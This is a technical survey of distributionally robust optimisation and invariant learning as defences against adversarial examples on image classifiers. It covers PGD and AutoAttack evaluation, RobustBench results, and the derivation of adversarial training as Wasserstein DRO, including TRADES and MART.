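# Distributionally robust and invariant learning as defences against adversarial examples

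## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and learning under distribution shift

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) train a machine-learning model to keep working on data that differs from its training data. Researchers developed them for ordinary changes, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or a camera moving to a new country. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on such inputs. Because an attack also makes the test data differ from the training data, several groups have tried DRO and invariance as defences. How well they work depends on what the attacker may do, how one measures the damage, and how well adversarial training already works.

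### What the attacker may do

Most of the measurements concern image classifiers, and most of those use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual definition of an attack. Take an input $x$ with correct class $c^*$, and let $p(c\mid x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $c$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

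$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c\mid x+\delta)\neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The left-hand condition requires a wrong answer, and the right-hand one keeps the change small. The threat model consists of the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, the norm, and what the attacker knows about the model. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, while a "black-box" attacker sees only its outputs.

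The $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The standard CIFAR-10 setting is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, which is hard to see. The attack is strong because it can change all 3,072 values at once. A perturbation that changes every value by the maximum amount has Euclidean length $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$. The common $\ell_2$ radius on CIFAR-10 is only 0.5, but an $\ell_2$ attacker can concentrate the change, for example by shifting a single colour value by half its range. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual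 $\ell_\infty$ radius is 4/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no successful $\delta$ exists within the radius. Nobody can search the whole region, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs on which every attack fails. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound, since a better attack may succeed where these did not.

Without a defence, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is zero. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a common type of convolutional network, classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until such a network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in roughly 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while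 real images of a class vary in about 10 to 20. A region of such high dimension fills nearly the whole space, so any photograph of a dog is very close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat". Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why the problem has been so hard to solve.

### Ordinary and adversarial training

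Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss $L$, a number that grows as the prediction $f_\theta(x)$ gets further from the label $y$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the data distribution, for which the training set stands in. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

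$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Each example now counts at the loss of its worst permitted version. For a deep network there is no formula for that worst version, so the training program has to search for it, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one step of the search as

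$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big),$$

with a random starting point $\delta^0$ inside the radius. Their settings are typical: $\varepsilon=8/255$, a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255, and ten steps.

If a colour value is 100 in the original image, the random start might put it at 105. If the gradient shows that raising this value would raise the loss, the program adds 2 and gets 107. If the sign is positive again at the next step, the value goes to 109, which exceeds the limit of 8, so the projection brings it back to 108. If the sign is negative instead, the value goes down to 105. The program updates all 3,072 values in parallel, since a single backward pass through the network gives every sign. It ignores the size of the gradient because each value has its own limit under $\ell_\infty$, so to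 a first approximation the best move is a full step for each of them. After ten steps, the program updates $\theta$ on $x+\delta^{10}$ as ERM would on $x$.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the search makes a training iteration with the ten-step attack take nine times as much computation as a regular one. PGD can also stop at a perturbation that is bad for the model while a worse one exists nearby, and a model can learn to resist PGD in ways that give little protection against attackers.

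### Why the training attack is a poor test

The clearest failures come from "fast" adversarial training, which reduces computation by replacing the ten attack steps with one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tests several such methods on a WideResNet-28-10. At a radius of 12/255, the plain one-step method produced a network with 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The network had learned to withstand only the one-step attack. Even a 50-step PGD attack can overstate a model's robustness. The method proposed in the same paper scored 51.31% at 8/255 under that attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a stronger test.

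A common reason for such gaps is gradient masking. PGD finds adversarial examples by following the gradient, so it can fail when a model's gradients are zero, noisy or misleading, even though the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker could find them another way. For example, if a model rounds its input before classifying it, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

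Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed set of four attacks meant to make this kind of self-deception harder. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary training loss, and the other targets particular wrong classes with a loss that does not go flat when the model is very confident. The third attack looks for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that make the model do worse. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. If Square Attack breaks inputs that the gradient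 attacks could not, gradient masking is a likely cause. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses AutoAttack to check for this and reports that the full set broke no inputs that the two PGD variants had missed on its models.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence, and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. The accuracy of a network built around a neural differential equation fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the testers added adversarial images made against a related model. The accuracy of a defence based on an unusual activation function fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, accept only models that have generally non-zero gradients, contain no randomness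 and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

This matters for DRO and invariant learning because, when a model is trained in an unfamiliar way, a robust accuracy measured with a few PGD steps is consistent with almost any level of real robustness, including none.

### Data from several environments

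The other line of research assumes no attacker. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and defines its problem. The learner receives data from $M$ training environments, or domains, each with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. It aims for low error in a test environment whose distribution differs from all of them and from which it sees no data. In the survey's example, a model might learn from sketches, cartoons and paintings in the PACS image collection and then have to classify photographs. Domain adaptation is an easier problem because the learner gets some data from the test environment.

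DRO approaches the problem by preparing for the worst. One chooses a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, the ambiguity set, and solves

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training distribution, the objective reduces to ERM. $\mathcal{U}$ can also contain every mixture of the training environments, or every distribution within some Wasserstein distance of the data, which measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ is crucial because the objective offers no guarantee about distributions outside it.

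Invariant learning assumes that a relationship that holds in every training environment, such as the one between a cow's shape and the label "cow", is more likely to hold in a new environment than one that varies between environments, such as the one between green grass and the same label. IRM applies this idea by training for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

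There is a decent argument that distributionally robust and invariant learning should help against adversarial attacks. If an attacker perturbs every image in a test set, the altered images have a new distribution, so a method that protects against enough changes of distribution ought to protect against this one. The adversarial training objective also has the same form as the DRO objective, since both minimise the worst-case loss over data. If adversarial perturbations work by disturbing fragile patterns that predict the label in the training data, a model that has learned to ignore unstable patterns leaves the attacker fewer patterns to exploit.

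The main reason to doubt that invariant learning and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can defend against adversarial examples is that the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the model. Adversarial images, unlike ordinary photographs, are computed from the classifier's gradients, so they change when the classifier does. Learning from sketches and paintings gives no obvious protection against a shift that does not exist until training is over. DRO is better suited in principle because its inner maximisation depends on the current model, but this helps only if $\mathcal{U}$ contains attacked images. If $\mathcal{U}$ consists of mixtures of the training environments, it contains no perturbed images, whatever the mixture weights.

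In their survey, Wang and colleagues reproduce an error bound by Albuquerque and colleagues for unseen environments, which assumes that the correct labelling is the same in every environment. One term in the bound is the distance from the test distribution to the nearest mixture of the training distributions. One may hope that this distance is modest when the environments are photographs and paintings, but there is no reason to expect that when an attacker chooses the test distribution to make the error large.

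In practice, robustness to one kind of change does not reliably carry over to another. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but the gap is large enough that transfer in the opposite direction, from corruptions to adversarial examples, should be measured rather than assumed. Robey's (2024) dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats adversarial examples and distribution shift in separate parts, with different algorithms for each.

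### Where adversarial training stands

Any rival has to beat, or at least usefully add to, a method that researchers have been improving since 2018. These are some CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench as of April 2026, at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255. Robust accuracy is the best known estimate after any adaptive attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images added to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
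| WideResNet-28-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | none |
| WideResNet-34-10, original PGD recipe (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| ResNet-18 (2022) | 85.71% | 52.48% | none |
| WideResNet-34-20 (2024) | 86.10% | 58.09% | none |
| PreActResNet-18 (2021) | 87.35% | 58.50% | 100 million generated |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million generated |

The last row is the record, set by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 and still ranked first in June 2026 by *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead names as most robust a version of the same network with an added operation, MeanSparse, at 75.28%, but that is its raw AutoAttack score. An adaptive attack that substitutes a usable gradient for the added operation lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

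Much of the rise from 44% to 74% came from data and size. The record model, a classifier for 32-pixel images, was trained on images generated by a diffusion model, using over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. That is at least a fortieth of the computation used to train the 6.7-billion-parameter Llama, which took about $4\times10^{22}$ operations by the rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use for language models. The classifier's training also differs slightly from the plain objective above, because it finds perturbations with PGD but uses TRADES, a loss that balances clean against attacked performance. A new method tested on a small network with no added images is more fairly compared with results in the low fifties.

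On ImageNet at 4/255, the top model in the May 2026 list from Croce and colleagues is a Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. The next entry has 59.56% robust accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), whose result is not on the list, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by training a one-billion-parameter model on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then fine-tuned briefly at full resolution with three steps. In a trial on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 2.0 points.

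Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared robust models with undefended models of the same or the nearest available architecture and found a mean drop in accuracy of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches are approximate, but the CIFAR-10 drop is 7.9 points when only exact matches are counted, so approximate matching does not explain that drop.

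More scale alone will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, which would take around $10^{30}$ operations to reach. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their record model got wrong, and often could not name the original class either. If people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had erased the object or turned it into something else, and without those the model scores 79.49%. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack was aimed at the network, not at people. Still, an 8/255 perturbation aimed at a robust model evidently does not always meet the definition's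 requirement that the change be invisible.

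## How adversarial training arises as a case of Wasserstein DRO

The value of DRO as a defence depends on whether its ambiguity set contains the distribution of the attacked data. One such set consists of every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the original data, where the distance is the furthest that any input has to move. These are exactly the distributions that an attacker with perturbation radius ε can produce, so the DRO objective is the same as the adversarial training objective. If the distance is instead an average over inputs, the attacker can move some inputs further than ε by moving others less, which makes the attack stronger.

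### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Let $P$ be the distribution of the original labelled images and $Q$ the distribution of the altered ones. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs of an original $(x,y)$ and an altered version $(x',y')$, in which the originals follow $P$ and the altered versions follow $Q$. It can be read as a transport plan that specifies how much of the probability mass at each original goes to each destination. Many plans turn $P$ into $Q$, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest transport cost among them.

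The attacker changes images but not their true labels. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, build this into the cost of a move:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\neq y'\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{y\neq y'\}$ equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, so a plan that turns any "cat" into a "dog" has infinite cost. For $1\le p<\infty$, the $p$-Wasserstein distance is

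$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_\pi\big[d^{\,p}\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the infimum runs over all couplings. For $p=\infty$, the largest move replaces the average:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_\pi\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{\pi}\, d .$$

The essential supremum is the maximum, ignoring moves that have probability zero.

Suppose that $P$ puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1 on a line, all with the same label, and $Q$ puts half at 0.1 and half at 1.3. The optimal transport plan moves 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 1.3. Then $W_1$ is the average move, 0.2, $W_2$ is the root mean square move, about 0.22, and $W_\infty$ is the longest move, 0.3. As $p$ rises, long moves count for more and the distance can only grow, so a ball of fixed radius contains fewer distributions.

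Other measures of distance between distributions do not suit this purpose. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for instance, compares how much probability two distributions give to the same points. If an attacker slightly brightens one pixel of every image, the old and new data sets may have no images in common, which makes the divergence infinite however small the change. A KL ball around the training data contains only reweighted versions of that data. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between adversarial training and Wasserstein balls, but no strong link with divergences of the KL family.

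### Why p = ∞ gives adversarial training

Adversarial training is equivalent to Wasserstein DRO when the ambiguity set contains every $Q$ with $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) derives this from the fact that $Q$ lies in the set exactly when some coupling of $P$ and $Q$ moves no mass by more than $\varepsilon$, apart from a set of probability zero.

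First, no $Q$ in the ball can do more damage than the pointwise attack, in which every input has the same perturbation limit. Under the coupling just described, each altered input $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of its original $x$ and has the same label. Its loss is therefore at most the largest loss anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Averaging over the pairs gives

$$\mathbb E_Q\big[L(f_\theta(x'),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P\Big[\max_{\|u-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(u),y)\Big].$$

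Second, some $Q$ in the ball does equal damage. For each $(x,y)$, let $T(x,y)$ be the worst input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Moving every image to $T(x,y)$ and keeping its label produces a new distribution. No image has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, so this distribution is in the ball, and its expected loss equals the right-hand side above. Hence

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]=\mathbb E_P\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

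Minimising both sides over $\theta$ gives DRO on the left and adversarial training on the right.

The argument needs some technical conditions, since a "worst input" may not exist and the maximum loss over infinitely many perturbations may not be a function that one can average. Pydi and Jog give precise conditions and show that carelessness about them has led to incorrect proofs elsewhere. The equality does hold for ordinary networks. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values, which covers both cross-entropy (the usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) and plain classification error. Pydi and Jog also show that, under a mild continuity condition, the attacker gains nothing from randomness, because a fixed rule that sends each image to one perturbed image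 already achieves the worst case.

The equivalence also allows results about transport to carry over to adversarial examples. For two equally common classes with distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$, Pydi and Jog give the lowest error that any classifier can have under attack as

$$\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big).$$

$D_\varepsilon$ is the share of each class's mass left unpaired after as much as possible has been paired with mass from the other class within a distance of $2\varepsilon$. An attacker can move both members of a pair to their midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. If 10% of each class can be paired, then $D_\varepsilon=0.9$ and every classifier, however it is trained, has an error of at least 5% under attack.

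### Finite p and the shared budget

For finite $p$ the attacker is at least as strong at the same radius, as Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove with the same map $T$. Since $T$ moves every image by at most $\varepsilon$, the average of the $p$-th powers of the moves is at most $\varepsilon^p$. The distribution that $T$ produces is thus also in the $p$-Wasserstein ball, and a maximum over the whole ball cannot be smaller than the loss at one of its members. This gives

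$$\mathbb E_P\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]\ \le\ \sup_{W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

with equality at $p=\infty$.

On a data set of $n$ examples, the finite-$p$ attacker chooses all the altered inputs together, subject to

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i'-x_i\|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon .$$

This is a distributional attack, which has one budget for the whole data set. The attacker can use less of it on images that are easy or impossible to flip, and more on the others.

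In a simple example, four equally weighted points lie on a line, all correctly classified, at distances 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0 from the decision boundary. A point counts as misclassified once it reaches the boundary. With a pointwise radius of 0.25, only the point at distance 0.1 can reach it, so accuracy falls to 75%.

The attacker now has a 1-Wasserstein budget of 0.25. Each point has a quarter of the mass, so flipping the nearest uses $0.25\times0.1=0.025$ of the budget and flipping the next uses $0.25\times0.3=0.075$. Moving mass from the point at distance 1.0 uses 1.0 per unit, so the remaining 0.15 is enough to move 0.15 units, or 60% of that point's mass. The misclassified mass is $0.25+0.25+0.15=0.65$, and accuracy falls to 35%.

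An attacker can split a point in a distribution this way, but can't split a single photograph. An attacker moving whole points could flip only two of these four, leaving 50%. The difference matters little in a large data set, because the worst attack needs to split at most one point. Staib and Jegelka bound the effect on a loss with limited slope by a term that shrinks as $1/n$.

The same calculation with other values of $p$, using a total budget of $0.25^p$ for the $p$-th powers of the moves, shows how the distributional attack turns into the pointwise one:

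| $p$ | Accuracy under attack at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 72% |
| ∞ | 75% |

Robust accuracies at the same radius but different $p$ are therefore not comparable. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 1 apart, so a 1-Wasserstein attacker with this radius can replace 3.1% of the images with any pictures, such as trucks that keep the label "cat". With $p=2$ the share is about 0.1%. Some of the errors under a finite-$p$ attack are thus ones that people would make too, though most of the attacker's advantage probably comes from subtler choices, as with the points at 0.1 and 0.3.

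### From distributions to single points

The supremum over $Q$ ranges over infinitely many distributions, which no program can search directly. Duality replaces it with a search around each data point and a single extra number. Let $c$ be the cost of moving an input, $W_c$ the cheapest total cost of turning one distribution into another, and $\rho$ the budget. For a $p$-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$, set $c=d^{\,p}$ and $\rho=\varepsilon^p$. Then

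$$\sup_{W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb E_P\big[\phi_\lambda(x,y)\big]\Big\},$$

$$\phi_\lambda(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{L(f_\theta(x'),y)-\lambda\,c(x',x)\big\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of transport. In $\phi_\lambda$, the attacker looks for the input $x'$ with the highest loss after the penalty for moving from $x$ is subtracted. There is no hard limit on the distance, but a long move has to raise the loss enough to outweigh its penalty. The term $\lambda\rho$ is the penalty for using the whole transport budget $\rho$. A very small $\lambda$ makes $\phi_\lambda$ large because long moves are penalised only lightly, while a very large $\lambda$ makes $\lambda\rho$ large. The two sides of the equation are equal at the $\lambda$ that attains the infimum.

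Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, derive this kind of formula step by step. The expected loss is linear in $Q$ and the ball is convex, so we can replace the constraint on $W_c(P,Q)$ with a penalty of $\lambda W_c(P,Q)$ and then choose the best $\lambda$. Since $W_c$ is the minimum expected transport cost over couplings, the attacker is choosing a coupling that maximises expected loss minus $\lambda$ times expected transport cost. A coupling can move each starting point independently of the others, so the best one sends each point to its best destination, which gives the expectation of $\phi_\lambda$.

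The four-point example confirms the formula. Let the loss be 1 for a misclassified point and 0 otherwise. For a point at distance $r$ from the boundary, the attacker gets 0 by leaving it in place or $1-\lambda r$ by moving it across, so $\phi_\lambda=\max(0,1-\lambda r)$. At $\lambda=1$ the four values are 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Adding $\lambda\rho=0.25$ gives 0.65, the misclassified mass found earlier. This is the minimum; the formula gives 0.70 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.80 at $\lambda=2$. At $\lambda=1$, the attacker gets 0 whether or not it moves the point at distance 1.0 across, so it is willing to move part of that point and leave the rest.

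Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state the duality for continuous losses and costs. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend it to any transport cost and any measurable loss that allows the supremum and expectation to be exchanged, and also cover the $p=\infty$ ball. The duality leaves a problem in one scalar, but according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025), this simplification requires being able to compute the expectation of $\phi_\lambda$. For a deep network, computing $\phi_\lambda$ means finding the worst input near each image, which is the original difficulty.

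### A penalty on input gradients

For a small ball, a first-order expansion avoids the search. Write $J(x,y)=L(f_\theta(x),y)$, and let the number $\delta$ now be the radius of the $p$-Wasserstein ball. Let $V(\delta)$ be the worst expected loss in that ball, so that $V(0)$ is the ordinary loss that ERM minimises. Bai and colleagues, who adapt a result of Bartl and co-workers, give for $p>1$ and a loss with bounded slope

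$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Big(\mathbb E_P\,\|\nabla_xJ(x,y)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}+o(\delta),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

Here $\nabla_xJ$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, not the weights. Its dual norm $\|\nabla_xJ\|_*$ is the most the loss can rise, to first order, when the input moves by one unit in the attacker's norm. For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full unit at once. For an $\ell_2$ attacker, it is the gradient's Euclidean length. The remainder $o(\delta)$ becomes negligible compared with $\delta$ as the ball shrinks.

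The exponent $q$ comes from Hölder's inequality. If the attacker moves an input by a distance $r$ in the best direction, the loss rises by about $r\|\nabla_xJ\|_*$. The attacker chooses $r$ for each input to maximise the average rise while keeping the average of $r^p$ within $\delta^p$. By Hölder's inequality, the largest average rise is the gradient term above, attained when $r$ is proportional to $\|\nabla_xJ\|_*^{\,q-1}$.

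Suppose two inputs have gradient norms of 1 and 7. When $p=\infty$, we have $q=1$ and the exponent $q-1$ is zero, so the attacker moves both inputs by $\delta$ and the expected loss rises by $4\delta$, the mean norm times $\delta$. When $p=2$, we have $q=2$ and the expected loss rises by $5\delta$, since $\sqrt{(1+49)/2}=5$. In this case the attacker moves the first input by only $0.2\delta$ and the second by $1.4\delta$.

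For a small radius, training against a Wasserstein ball is close to ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the input gradients. Pointwise adversarial training penalises the average size, while a finite $p$ puts extra weight on the inputs where the loss is steepest. With $p=\infty$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the corresponding attack moves every pixel by $\delta$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack used in fast adversarial training. Repeating the step with projection gives PGD.

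For some simple models the penalty is exact at any radius. In logistic regression with weights $w$, fixed labels and a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$, the worst expected loss equals the ordinary loss plus $\delta\|w\|_*$. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) gives general sufficient conditions for this kind of equality, with applications to regression and classification. Deep networks are too nonlinear for it to hold. A network can have small gradients at its training images, and therefore a small penalty, but still have a large worst-case loss because it misclassifies images a short distance away. The catastrophic overfitting of one-step training at a radius of 12/255 shows how badly the linear approximation can fail.

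### TRADES and MART in the same form

The derivation so far covers a loss that depends only on the altered image. TRADES and MART, two widely used variants of adversarial training, also use the clean image. TRADES trains the network to classify the clean image correctly and to make nearly the same prediction on the altered one. MART trains the network to classify the altered image correctly, and penalises differences between its predictions on the two images more heavily when it is less confident about the clean image. Neither loss fits into the basic objective, because a distribution $Q$ over altered images alone does not include the originals.

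Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, get round this by duplicating the image. Each training example becomes a triple $(x,x,y)$, and the attacker may turn it into $(x',x'',y')$. The cost is infinite if $x''$ differs from $x$ or $y'$ differs from $y$, so any attack with finite cost changes only the first copy. The loss can then use both $x'$ and $x$:

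| Method | Loss on the triple $(x',x,y)$ |
|---|---|
| PGD training with a clean term | $\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'),y)$ |
| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(f_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x))$ |
| MART, altered | $\mathrm{BCE}(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,(1-f_\theta(x)_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(f_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x))$ |

CE is cross-entropy, and KL is the KL divergence between the class probabilities predicted for the clean and attacked images. BCE is cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight on the attacked image. In MART, $f_\theta(x)_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the clean image. The KL term has weight $0.1\beta$ when this probability is 0.9 and $0.7\beta$ when it is 0.3. The original MART applies the BCE term to the attacked image,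 as Birrell and Ebrahimi write it, and finds $x'$ by maximising cross-entropy alone. Bui and colleagues apply the BCE term to the clean image and find $x'$ by maximising the whole loss in the table. Their theorem requires the search for $x'$ and the training to use the same loss, so it does not cover the original MART.

Bui and colleagues recover the usual adversarial training methods by setting the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$ to the distance between them if that is at most $\varepsilon$, and to infinity otherwise, with a budget of $\varepsilon$. Every permitted move costs at most $\varepsilon$, so the average cost cannot exceed the budget, and the only effective constraint is the infinite cost of moving farther than $\varepsilon$. In the dual formula, the optimal multiplier $\lambda$ tends to zero, leaving only the maximum over the $\varepsilon$-ball around each image. Birrell and Ebrahimi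 restate the result more plainly, with a cost that is zero inside the ball and infinite outside.

The construction covers any training method that averages the maximum of some reasonably behaved function of $(x',x,y)$ over a ball. Bringing TRADES and MART under one formula is useful because a change to the transport cost then applies to both, but the formula does not explain why either method works.

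### Softening the edge of the ball

Bui and colleagues then change the cost. Instead of jumping to infinity at $\varepsilon$, it starts to rise steeply there:

$$\hat c(x,x')=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } \|x-x'\|<\varepsilon,\\[2pt] \varepsilon+\dfrac{\|x-x'\|-\varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A small $\tau$ recovers the hard-ball constraint. With a larger $\tau$, the attacker may perturb some images by more than $\varepsilon$, as long as the average transport cost stays within the budget. The dual multiplier $\lambda$ then matters and has to be learned during training.

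In each training step, the program first searches for $x'$ by taking PGD-like steps up the loss. After each one, it pulls $x'$ towards $x$ with a force proportional to $\lambda$, rather than projecting it back into the ball. It then compares the batch's average transport cost with $\varepsilon$. If the average is lower, it reduces $\lambda$ so that the next attacks can move further, and if the average is higher, it raises $\lambda$. Finally, it updates the weights on the clean and altered images.

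In hard-ball training, how far one image may move does not depend on the other images. The soft penalty applies the same $\lambda$ to every image, and $\lambda$ depends on how far the attacker has been moving images on average. An image near the decision boundary can move slightly further than $\varepsilon$ while others stay closer to their original positions. Bui and colleagues argue that this use of global information distinguishes their method from training with a fixed $\lambda$, where each image's search is again independent of the others.

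The edge is still fairly hard in practice. Bui and colleagues found that $\tau$ worked well at twice the step size, which is 4/255 on CIFAR-10. At that setting, moving an image by 9/255 instead of 8/255 raises its transport cost from 0.031 to about 0.28, nine times the average budget. Yet in their training run the average $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbations rose from 0.031 to 0.034, which exceeds the budget even without counting the higher cost beyond the edge. The learned penalty weight evidently did not keep the attack within its nominal budget. Any gain in accuracy could therefore come partly from training on slightly larger perturbations, so a fair test also has to include hard-ball training at 0.034.

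### The search is as hard as before

At $p=\infty$, DRO over a $W_\infty$ ball and adversarial training minimize the same objective, so implementing either one gives the same program and the same network. The robust accuracies of adversarially trained models are therefore already results of Wasserstein DRO, and the theorem gives no reason to expect better ones.

The DRO problem is convex in the distribution $Q$, but that doesn't make the search easier, because finding the worst $Q$ still requires finding the worst $x'$ for each image, and a network's loss is not concave in $x'$. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding worst-case perturbations is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, the common kind that replaces negative values with zero. PGD remains a heuristic for this search, whether the problem is called adversarial training or DRO.

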